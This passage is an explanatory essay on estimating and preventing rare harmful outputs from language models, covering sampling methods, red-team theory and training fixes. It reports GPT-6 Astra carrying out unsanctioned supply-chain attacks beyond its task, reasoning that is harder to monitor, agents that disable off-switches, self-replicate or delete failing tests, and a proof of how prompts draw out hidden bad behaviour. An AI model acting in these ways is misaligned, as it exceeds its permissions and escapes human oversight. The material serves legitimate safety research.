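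The method has serious limits, and Jones and colleagues state most of them. They fit the line to ten points, so a different set of test queries can give a different forecast, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. They expect the method to work at that scale, but Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to what they see. The forecasts are therefore better suited to a product whose future traffic resembles its past traffic than to one whose attackers invent new methods.

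### Estimating rare outputs without sampling them

A different approach is to estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ran their models at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the input. They then asked how likely the model was to produce a particular next token when given a random input of a certain kind, such as a string of English words or fragments of program code.

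One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distorted mix in which the event is much more common, then corrects for the distortion. Suppose that one input in a million normally triggers the event, but one in ten does in the distorted mix. These inputs are then 100,000 times too common, so each hit counts as only 1/100,000 of a hit. A thousand draws produce about 100 hits, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. A thousand ordinary draws would almost certainly have produced no hits.

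The other family is activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers the event. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. The tester runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or scores, and estimates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the event. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.

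"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method, importance sampling and activation extrapolation, on networks with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The tests used tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. With only 65,536 runs per method, importance sampling did best, activation extrapolation came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

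Importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose input can't be recovered from its output. Nobody can find an input that yields a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. A capable model might likewise have bad behaviours that no feasible search would find. But Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, despite its poorer results, mainly because it could give developers a new way to make bad outputs rarer. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of such outputs. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, an established method in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

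Later work casts some doubt on these results. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. They also find that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tends to overestimate.

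Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the simulated activations that come closest to the event, generates new ones around them, and repeats. Nine stages that each keep one activation in ten can reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did better than the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer networks and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the recombining method could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

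Both papers estimate how likely very small networks are to output a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that an operator worried about one token could block it, and that the behaviours people fear involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. None of these methods can yet estimate how often a current AI agent will do something harmful.

### Rates of misconduct in 2026

Testers still measure current agents by running them and counting the bad outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for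 GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the attacker slips harmful code into a program that other people install.

AISI ran these tests in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra also started from a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports, which may have made unusual routes more attractive. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

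The 29.2% is therefore a failure probability for one demanding situation without the usual safeguards. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would also require knowing how often real tasks resemble the test and how many attacks the safeguards miss. For example, if one task in 100,000 resembled the test and the safeguards missed one attack in 100, the rate would be about three in 100 million. Those two figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure.

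The choice of situation can even reverse a comparison between models. In the system card describing Astra's safety tests, OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office settings. But AISI found Astra several times more likely than Sol to carry out an unsanctioned attack. These findings are compatible, because a model can behave better on everyday work and worse on hard security problems. A single misconduct rate for Astra would therefore depend on how much of each kind of work was included.

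In another 2026 evaluation, AISI compared two simulated networks using seven models over 122 runs, an average of only about 17 per model. AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of these actions. OpenAI explains that AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers, but had not told the agents how they could and could not use that access.

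Samples this small leave wide margins of error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test of hacking ability in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same calculation as for clean safety tests, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. An agent that behaved well in all 12 runs could have a misconduct rate just as high.

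More runs would narrow those margins but would not fix what AISI calls the main limitation of its Astra results, which is that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently because of them. It might therefore misbehave more or less often in real use than in the test. All the statistical methods above assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

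## Prompts that draw out a rare behaviour

The third sense of "unavoidable" concerns people who deliberately look for a bad output. A model can behave well on nearly everything users send it and still have some unusual prompt that makes it misbehave almost every time. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a prompt exists for every model that meets certain conditions. The proof is mathematically sound, so the dispute is about whether real models meet those conditions.

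### A model as a mixture of two parts

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, a rule scores every sentence for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's alignment on that behaviour is the average score of the sentences it writes.

They then describe the model as a weighted mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

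P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

This is equivalent to a program that tosses a heavily biased coin once, before any text exists, and then lets one of two smaller programs write everything. Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. In a well-trained model it is tiny.
- β measures how far apart the two parts are. Take some text written by the ill-behaved part, let that part write one more sentence, and divide the sentence's probability under the ill-behaved part by its probability under the well-behaved part. The natural logarithm of this ratio must average more than β, however long the earlier text is. With β = 1, a typical sentence from the ill-behaved part is about 2.7 times as probable there as in the well-behaved part.
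- γ is a negative number that limits how good the ill-behaved part can be. After any prompt whatsoever, its average score is at most γ.

### How each sentence shifts the odds

Someone who sees only the text can work out which part probably wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part after a text s are the original odds multiplied by how much better that part predicts s:

odds after s = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

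The mixture's next-word probabilities follow the same rule, because the probability of a continuation is the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the text so far. A prompt therefore changes the weights of the two parts even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

If the prompt is typical of the ill-behaved part, each sentence multiplies the odds of that part by about e^β. After n sentences the odds are about α × e^(βn), so they are even when n = ln(1/α)/β. With β = 1, this takes about 14 sentences for α = 10^−6 and about 28 for α = 10^−12.

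| Sentences in the prompt (β = 1) | Weight of the ill-behaved part, α = 10^−6 | Weight of the ill-behaved part, α = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million | one in a trillion |
| 5 | one in 6,700 | one in 6.7 billion |
| 10 | 2.2% | one in 45 million |
| 14 | 55% | one in 830,000 |
| 18 | 98.5% | one in 15,000 |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |

Making the ill-behaved part a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed to draw it out. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary testing, because ten times as many clean test runs means an attacker needs only 2.3/β more sentences.

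The exact statement, theorem 1, says that there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. Here ε is any margin above zero. With β = 1, α = 10^−6 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 17.5, so 18 sentences are enough. The two extra terms pay for near-complete dominance by the ill-behaved part instead of a tie. The result is an upper bound, and shorter prompts may work.

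Text typical of the well-behaved part shifts the odds back towards it. If an operator puts such text in front of the user's prompt as standing instructions, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to its length. The model's own replies, such as polite refusals, have the same effect because they stay in the context. Both defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but under the theorem's conditions such a prompt still exists.

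Theorem 4 covers a system that generates n answers and returns the best one. Wolf and colleagues assume a perfect judge, so a bad answer gets through only if all n come from the ill-behaved part. If that part has weight w, this happens with probability w^n. In the example with α = 10^−6, w is 77% after 15 sentences, and choosing the best of ten answers cuts the chance of a bad one to 7%. Three more sentences raise that chance to 86%. In general, choosing the best of n answers lengthens the required prompt by ln(n)/β sentences, while the operator's computing bill grows in proportion to n.

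### Greedy decoding is exposed too

These prompts change the model's probabilities before any token is sampled. Wolf and colleagues note that their prompts also work against greedy decoding, because the whole distribution has moved towards the ill-behaved part.

Suppose the next token decides whether a reply is acceptable. The ill-behaved part gives the bad token 90% and a good token 10%, and the well-behaved part always picks the good one. With α = 10^−6 and β = 1, ten typical sentences raise the bad token's probability to 1.9%. A system that samples then produces it about once in 50 runs, while a greedy system never does. After 14 sentences the probability is 49%, and the greedy system still never produces the bad token. After 15 it is 69%, and the greedy system produces it every time.

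Greedy decoding does give some protection. An attacker who tries the ten-sentence prompt 50 times against the sampling system has a 62% chance of at least one success, while retrying doesn't help against a deterministic system. But the attacker can get past greedy decoding by adding five more sentences, and the longer prompt then produces the failure every time. This is strong evidence against the commenter's suggestion that a deterministic solution would be enough, at least for attacks of this kind.

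### Whether real models fit the picture

The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. Those limits matter because a positive probability alone does not guarantee that a prompt can draw the behaviour out. For example, a machine might roll dice before every sentence and be rude once in a million times, whatever came before. It could be rude at any point, but no prompt would make the next sentence more likely to be rude. In the framework's terms, a part that is rude throughout has a weight of 10^−6 over one sentence, 10^−12 over two, and zero in the limit, so there is no fixed weight α above zero.

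The theorem therefore applies only if misbehaviour persists, so that earlier text is evidence about later text. Softmax makes every string possible, but it does not guarantee this persistence. Real language models depend heavily on context, which makes them much less like the dice machine, but how closely they resemble a two-part mixture is an empirical question.

Wolf and colleagues argue that a mixture is natural because the training text comes from many sources, some toxic and some polite. Anyone can sort these sources into two groups and add up their weights, but this describes the training data better than it describes a network that has since gone through further training. They also show that a simple classifier, reading the internal activations of Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, separates desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy on average across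 100 behaviours. This is weaker support than it may look, because a model that reliably refuses to make racist remarks also has to distinguish them from other remarks, and it could do so without containing a racist part.

The main experiment is more direct. The researchers took Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model that Meta had trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned a copy to show the undesired side of the trait agreeableness. The copy stood in for the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy. Its answers turned bad after about three sentences of this text, close to the estimate of ln(1/α)/β from the measured probabilities. A standard aligning instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

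In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which corresponds to an α between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. If a part that rare can take over within a few sentences, low rates of bad behaviour in ordinary use offer little reassurance. But these values of α come from comparing the model with the fine-tuned copy, and any two sufficiently different models would show a large gap. The experiment shows that bad text in the prompt can quickly produce bad text in the answer, roughly along the predicted curve, but not that a part with that weight was there beforehand.

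Later work adds support for the Bayesian account. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model's apparent belief in a concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the prompt contains more examples, slowly at first and then suddenly. The table above has the same shape. The paper also studies activation steering, in which an operator adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activations. It treats steering as a change in the starting odds, which combines with the evidence in the prompt. If this is right, an operator could use steering to lower α while the model runs, and Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model at that stage. *Blink of an eye* (2025) starts from a different point and reaches a similar theory, in which an attack works when an unaligned component gives the current text a much higher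 probability than the aligned component does.

The next condition is that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text grows. The gap might shrink, since after many sentences both parts may continue the established topic and style. An appendix to Wolf and colleagues' paper relaxes the condition to let the gap fade slowly. If the k-th sentence adds β/√k to the logarithm of the odds, instead of β, the tie at α = 10^−6 and β = 1 comes after about 58 sentences instead of 14. If it adds only β/k^2, the total stays below about 1.6β, so with β = 1 even an endless prompt raises the odds by a factor of about five. The conclusion depends on which of these is closer to the truth, and tests with short prompts can't settle that for long ones.

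A model's context window, the longest text it can take into account, limits the length of a prompt. Wolf and colleagues mention this limit as a possible guardrail, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt to go wrong. But with β = 1 and room for 1,000 sentences, the window protects the model only if α is below about 10^−434. The limit helps more if β is small. At β = 0.01, 1,000 sentences raise the odds by a factor of 22,000, which is too little to make up for an α of one in a million.

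Further training could in principle bring α to zero, and the theorem would then no longer apply. The usual training instead aims to lower the rate of bad answers on the prompts used in training. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Wolf and colleagues suspect that this makes bad behaviour rarer but also separates it more sharply from everything else. Their estimate of β for the Llama model was about five times larger after safety training than before, on both behaviours they tested.

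An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose training cuts α from 10^−2 to 10^−8 and raises β from 1 to 5. Bad answers become a million times rarer in ordinary use, but the number of sentences needed for a tie falls from 4.6 to 3.7. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and two behaviours in one family of models are weak evidence for it.

### The Waluigi effect

A few weeks before Wolf and colleagues' paper first appeared, Nardo (2023) made a similar claim informally in a LessWrong post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite. Waluigi is Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. In Nardo's account, a chatbot is a mixture of characters that fit the text so far, including a sincere "luigi" and a "waluigi" that only pretends to be one.

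One reason the post gives is that rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a strict rule is also a hint that someone will break it. Another is that describing a character takes a lot of information, but once it has been described, specifying its opposite takes very little more. Fiction also tends to pair a hero with a villain who is the hero's opposite.

Nardo also conjectured that long conversations will typically end with the waluigi in control. The waluigi can say anything a sincere character would, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against it, but a single rebellious line permanently rules out the sincere character. A commenter replied with a calculation which assumed that the sincere character always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the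 sincere character, and the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, not 100%, as the conversation gets longer.

Other commenters pointed out that a limited context window changes the result. If the window holds only the last ten outputs, the pretender's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, however long the good behaviour has lasted. The chance of a B on each draw is then at least about 1 in 2,050, so one will eventually appear. If the pretender always produces B after its first one, the change is permanent. Nardo accepted much of this but conceded that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck elsewhere, for example by repeating the same word forever.

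Greedy decoding would prevent the switch in this toy case, because B is never the more probable output. Randomness can therefore cause a model to drift into bad behaviour by itself. Removing the randomness helps in that situation, but not when an attacker has already written the bad text into the prompt.

The original evidence for the effect was mostly anecdotal. Nardo pointed to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile, though one commenter suspected that people had selected the most striking examples. Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some worrying statements, such as a wish not to be shut down, became more common with more RLHF. Those experiments show that training can have unwanted effects, but not that it makes the opposite of each trained property easier to reach. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that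 training should not have this second effect for simple properties that already appear in the training data along with their opposites. Wolf and colleagues' fivefold increase in β is consistent with Nardo's claim, but it has the same weaknesses here as in their own argument.

### Whether attackers face the same uncertainty

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from a different theory, which concerns a learner that answers yes-or-no questions one at a time and is told the right answer after each guess. For a given set of possible answer patterns, the Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that a hostile questioner can force on even the best learner. They treat a model's reply as a series of guesses about whether each token belongs to the safe response, so this number limits how well anyone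 can guarantee the model's behaviour.

Earlier results in complexity theory show that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can compute this number in general, even approximately. Developers therefore cannot calculate in advance how many mistakes a model will make on a forbidden request. Spelda and Stritecky point out that attackers can't either, and call this safety symmetry. They argue that this favours responsible users, who can work with a model that its developers have tested and repaired.

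The result holds only if attackers can use the model solely through prompts and the list of preferred safe responses stays private. The symmetry fails if malicious people have corrupted the training data, for example by rewarding harmful responses whenever a trigger word appears. It also weakens if developers publish the preferred responses for the sake of public participation, so Spelda and Stritecky propose collecting preferences openly and using them to generate a second, private set of responses.

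Their experiments consist of a few requests about one question from complexity theory. When they gave the models a document containing the preferred answer, they could predict how the reply would begin. A misleading hint led GPT-4o to give a wrong answer.

The argument has less bearing on attacks than the word "symmetry" suggests. The hardness result concerns calculating a worst-case number for an arbitrary set of responses, and the calculation might be much easier for a particular model's set. An attacker also doesn't need the number. They can try a hundred prompts and see which ones work, whereas a developer who wants a guarantee has to account for every prompt that anyone might try. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and claim only that it is computationally hard to steer a model towards the precise opposite of its preferred safe responses. Most attackers wouldn't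 need to do that, since any of the many wordings of a harmful answer would serve their purpose.

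## Whether a bad thought that is never acted on counts

An attacker gets nothing from a harmful answer that never leaves the system. Roko's question on LessWrong was about this case, in which the system comes up with something wicked and a later component cancels it. People who disagree about whether this is a failure often mean different things by "thought".

### Three meanings of "thought"

The most familiar meaning of "thought" is written reasoning, which sampling affects as directly as it affects the answer. A line such as "the user won't notice if I invent the source" may appear in one run and not in the next thousand.

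An internal representation is a pattern in the network's activations. Sampling affects it only indirectly, through the tokens already in the context. Some people on LessWrong have argued that a language model has no hidden state worth worrying about, because the program discards the activations once the reply is finished. Others answered that the program stores many of them while it generates the reply and uses them to produce later tokens. Both points are correct. The text and the model's parameters fully determine the stored activations, but a person who reads the text may still not know how the network represents it.

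A simulated plan is a course of action that a system works out in order to judge it. Sampling matters here only if the system generates its plans by random draws. A language model that writes out three options generates them this way, but a chess engine that goes through the legal moves in order does not.

The commenter's claim that any non-determinism makes bad thoughts unavoidable therefore fits written reasoning best. Simulated plans include bad thoughts simply because a program comparing options has to look at the poor ones. Every losing move a chess engine examines counts as an undesired thought, even if the engine is deterministic.

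### Judging a system by what comes out

One participant in Roko's thread defended the functional view by arguing that generating horrible lines of thought in order to reject them may be necessary for good results. What matters, in this participant's view, is that people do not end up worse off for having invented AI. Another argued that there is no point in judging a system by its thoughts, because nobody will be able to read them unless the tools for reading a network's internals work perfectly.

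The argument from ignorance rests on a confusion between what makes a system bad and how anyone can tell. The functional view covers a system's behaviour on every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Suppose two systems give identical replies to a million test questions, but one writes in its reasoning that it should behave until the supervision stops. Someone who cares only about outputs still has good reason to take that line seriously, because it is evidence about how the system would behave on inputs the test left out. Reading a system's reasoning is useful even if it misses some bad thoughts.

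In a related discussion, Roko applied an extreme form of the functional view to an AI that copies a particular person. Roko argued that if the copy would make the same choices as the person in all circumstances, including when nobody is looking, then what goes on inside it doesn't matter. A critic replied that a system might imitate the person only until it was safe to stop. Roko answered that such a system would not meet the criterion, which is mathematical, like a building's centre of mass, and exists whether or not anyone can measure it exactly. This answers the objection to the definition but doesn't help a tester find out which systems meet it.

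Roko also imagined an AI that contains a copy of Satan. The program works out how Satan would rank possible sentences, picks one at random between the 2nd and 5th percentiles of his ranking, and then destroys the copy. Is this system misaligned because of what it contains? One reply was that the inner motive is real even if it has no power, and that people should try to measure how much influence it has. This seems the most useful answer in the exchange. If the program reads the ranking directly from Satan's mind, his wishes only push the output toward sentences he dislikes. If it has to ask him, he may guess what the ranking is for and put the most damaging sentences near the bottom.

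A model's thoughts are useful as evidence only while people can read them. Training a model to avoid objectionable reasoning text can remove the text without changing the model's behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. However, most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors.

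Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything down. This choice alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not say that Astra's own reasoning was necessarily harder to monitor.

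### Suffering and power

The participant who defended the functional view made an exception for AIs that suffer terribly while computing or that run simulations of people being tortured. Building such an AI might leave people worse off by their own standards. The participant considered this technically an alignment problem, but worried that most people would not care as long as they didn't have to watch.

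This exception conflicts with the functional view more sharply than anything else in the thread. Two programs can have the same input-output mapping even if one looks up its answers in a huge table and the other simulates a crowd of people to get them. If those simulated people can suffer, running the second program does harm that the mapping leaves out, and filtering the output can't prevent it because the harm has already happened. Nobody has settled whether a computation can suffer, but a text can certainly describe pain without anyone suffering, as war novels do.

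Another participant dismissed an AI's words and thoughts as irrelevant and cared only about what it can do in the world. An AI that can earn money and buy server capacity, or break into other computers, can keep itself running without anyone's help. Copies of it would then compete on the internet, those better at surviving would spread, and the process might end in a takeover. All of this could happen without the AI ever having a bad thought, just as a computer virus spreads without intending to.

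An agent's capability determines how much harm it could do, which is a good reason to limit its permissions. But two agents with the same skills and access can behave very differently, depending on which plans they form and pursue. So even someone who cares only about effects in the world has a practical reason to care about the thoughts that lead to them.

### Plans that only a barrier stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a design rule that is nearly the opposite of the functional view. According to *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, a good design never brings the AI into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch.

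The argument is that everything that happens inside a computer follows from its designers' choices, so running a search for ways to hurt them is already a mistake, even if a barrier stops every result. Such a barrier is also hard to trust. If the plan is to let an AI look for ways onto the internet and make sure that it finds none, the designers have to foresee every route, and a very capable search may consider kinds of route that have not occurred to them. Arbital gives the example of an AI that produces mobile phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, but acknowledges that people might have guarded against any example they can write down.

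This scheme keeps barriers as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a containment shell, but its engineers do not expect the core to melt. Likewise, Arbital recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet, though its designers should be astonished if it ever tries to connect. If it does try, they should find out which of their assumptions was wrong. On this view, a bad plan therefore counts even if a filter catches it, because it shows that something is wrong with the design.

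A natural reply is that every search has to consider bad candidates. A route planner, for example, has to examine a road to discover that it ends in a river. This is consistent with the principle, because the planner is searching for good routes, not for ways to harm the driver. But Arbital concedes that many searches designers want also lead to searches they don't want. If an AI that looks for the best way to fetch coffee is clever enough, it will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

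This is harder to deal with than the road into the river, as an example with invented numbers shows. A robot scores each plan by the chance that the coffee arrives. Going to fetch it scores 95%, because someone may switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch first scores 99%. The designers subtract ten points from any plan that disables the switch, which lowers this one to 89%. The search then finds a plan that scores 98%, in which the robot leaves the switch alone but locks the door to the room that contains it. The penalty does not apply, so the robot chooses this plan. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

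The route planner's own scoring rejects the road into the river, but the robot's scoring favours the harmful plan, and only the penalty prevents the robot from choosing it. This difference is more informative about a system than whether a bad candidate ever came up. It also helps to distinguish bad thoughts that arise by chance from those that the design produces. If a random draw adds a bad line to a model's reasoning, the model may build on it, but often has no tendency to return to the idea. A search that gives a harmful plan a high score will keep returning to that plan and its variants, even on a fully deterministic machine.

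Arbital does not claim to offer a way to build a system that follows the principle. If designers make the AI want an off switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a motive to change what people want. They could try to stop the AI from thinking about the switch at all, but any accurate model of its surroundings will include the switch.

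### Judging thoughts as they arise

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AI systems that work like the human brain, would design such a system's motivation to reject bad thoughts. In his account of the brain, a thought can trigger a bodily reaction, such as goosebumps or a release of stress hormones, and the brain learns which thoughts should trigger one. He calls the learned functions behind these reactions thought assessors. An AI's programmers could choose their own set of thought assessors.

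Some of the assessors would score safety, for example whether a plan involves the AI being helpful or deceiving someone. Others would score progress on the task, such as designing a better solar panel. Byrnes also suggests adding about 30,000 more, one for each word in the dictionary. Their scores would not influence the system, but would give its programmers a rough idea of what it was thinking about.

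The system then has to combine the scores to decide whether to accept the plan, and adding them up would be a mistake. Suppose a plan scores −5 for honesty, −5 for avoiding harm and +100 for helpfulness. Its total is 90, so it would pass despite being dishonest and harmful. Byrnes would instead set minimum scores, or make each extra point on a scale count for less than the last.

Training the assessors is harder. The AI could watch videos in which people have labelled moments of kindness or deceit. But an AI that sees Alice deceive Bob may learn to dislike deception by anyone, when the aim was for it to dislike deceiving people itself. Byrnes would find the first result frightening, because such an AI might set out to stop people from lying. The alternative is for people to let the AI act and label what it does, but this may be dangerous and does not distinguish lying from getting caught.

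The assessors will also encounter plans unlike anything in their training. Treating every doubtful plan as bad would be cautious, but the AI might then do nothing. Byrnes expects that developers would respond by reducing the caution until the system became useful, with no assurance that enough caution would remain. He says he knows of no good plan for making an AI with a chosen motivation. According to a summary posted under *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revised conclusion of his series makes the design of reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour, a research priority.

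Bad thoughts still occur in such a system, and the risk depends on how often they arise and how often the assessors miss them. Unlike an outside barrier, the score that rejects a plan also guides what the system considers next, so the system has no incentive to get around the rejection. This advantage holds only where the assessors judge correctly. If they mistake one kind of harmful plan for a helpful one, a powerful search for highly rated plans will tend to find plans of that kind.

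### Four cases

The positions agree about many systems. Four cases bring out where they part.

| Case | Only the mapping matters | Suffering inside matters too | Only power in the world matters | Non-adversarial principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine examines a losing move | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection, since the engine's own scoring rejects the move |
| A person has an intrusive thought | No objection | The person's distress counts | No objection | Does not apply, since nobody designed the person |
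| A planner models a fraud in order to detect it | No objection if only warnings come out | Objection only if the simulated people can suffer | Depends on whether the planner can move money | Literal breach, though the search serves the bank |
| An agent's next step reads and acts on its last thought | The action counts | The action counts, as does any suffering | Depends on what the agent can reach | The design is at fault if the agent's goal favours the bad thought |

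Suppose the chess engine evaluates taking a pawn with its queen. It searches the opponent's replies, finds one that captures the queen, and drops the move. Searching for the best way to beat itself sounds like the kind of search Arbital warns against, but the result only lowers the move's score, and an engine that skipped the search would play the move and lose the queen. A simple engine that searches to a fixed depth examines the same losing moves in the same order every time, so removing randomness from a system would not prevent bad thoughts of this kind.

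The intrusive thought is closer to sampling, because the person doesn't choose to have it. Someone waiting for a train suddenly pictures pushing a stranger onto the tracks, and recoils. Few people would think worse of them for it, and the example fits Byrnes's account well, since the thought arises and a strong reaction rejects it. We would judge the person differently if they came back to the idea every day and worked out which platform had no cameras. Nobody has been hurt in either case. On the functional view, the two cases therefore differ only as evidence of what the person may do later, though that evidence is often enough for others to step in.

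In the fraud case, a bank's program works out how a dishonest employee could steal €50,000 when any payment above €10,000 needs a second signature. The best plan it finds is six payments of about €8,300 to an invented supplier, and the program then checks the accounts for payments that fit this pattern. The search favours the harmful plan, but the plan goes only to the part of the program that looks for fraud and never becomes a candidate for action. The same search would be dangerous if the program could also make payments, or if it wrote the plan to a log that employees could read. The log would be an output of the system, so it would count under the functional view.

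Thoughts and outputs are hardest to separate in agents. Suppose a coding agent writes a note that the last test keeps failing and that deleting it would make the whole set pass. The next step reads the note and deletes the test. The note was an internal thought if we take the whole run as the system, but an output if we take only the step that wrote it. All the positions can object to the deletion. If the next step rejects the note instead, they disagree, because on the functional view of the whole run nothing has gone wrong. A follower of the non-adversarial principle would still ask why the idea came up. If the agent's goal is only to make the tests pass, deleting one serves that goal, and the agent may later rewrite the test so that it always passes.

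On the functional view, an operator also has less time to act here than in the other cases, because the step after the note may already be a command. An operator who lets the agent run commands without approval can stop the deletion only by checking the note or the command before the command runs.

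## Making safety part of what the system does: training, filters and voting

An operator cannot guarantee that a model that samples its outputs will never draft something bad, but training makes bad drafts less frequent and a filter lets fewer of them out. Voting makes the system sample several times before it settles on an output. If any of these methods works well enough, the system handles undesired outputs in the sense of the commenter's third premise.

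### Training against answers the model rarely gives

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and a separate reward model scores each answer. The training program then makes answers that scored above average more probable and the others less probable. This procedure directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model happens to write it, a weakness that motivates *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025).

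If an abusive answer has a probability of one in a million, a training run that draws 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never producing it. In that case, training changes the answer's probability only indirectly, by making other answers more likely or by teaching the model to avoid similar ones. As the model improves, it also produces fewer bad answers to learn from.

The researchers' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write the bad answers. For each prompt, the second model aims at a distorted version of the first model's probabilities:

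target probability of an answer ∝ (its current probability) × exp(−c × its reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and c sets how strongly the distortion favours low rewards. If ordinary answers score +5, the abusive one scores −5, and c is 1, the abusive answer gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, over the ordinary ones, so its share rises from one in a million to about 2%. The formula includes the current probability to keep the search on bad answers that the first model might actually write.

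The second model matches its target only roughly, so the program corrects for the difference with importance sampling, the technique Wu and Hilton used to estimate rare probabilities. Each training step combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's own answers with an update that lowers its probability of giving the bad answers the second model has found. As the first model improves, the target shifts, and the second model moves on to the bad answers that remain most likely.

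Zhao and colleagues ran one test small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They gave DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the single prompt "This man is a", limited its output to two tokens, and counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first but then barely lowered it further. Their method, RePULSe, kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

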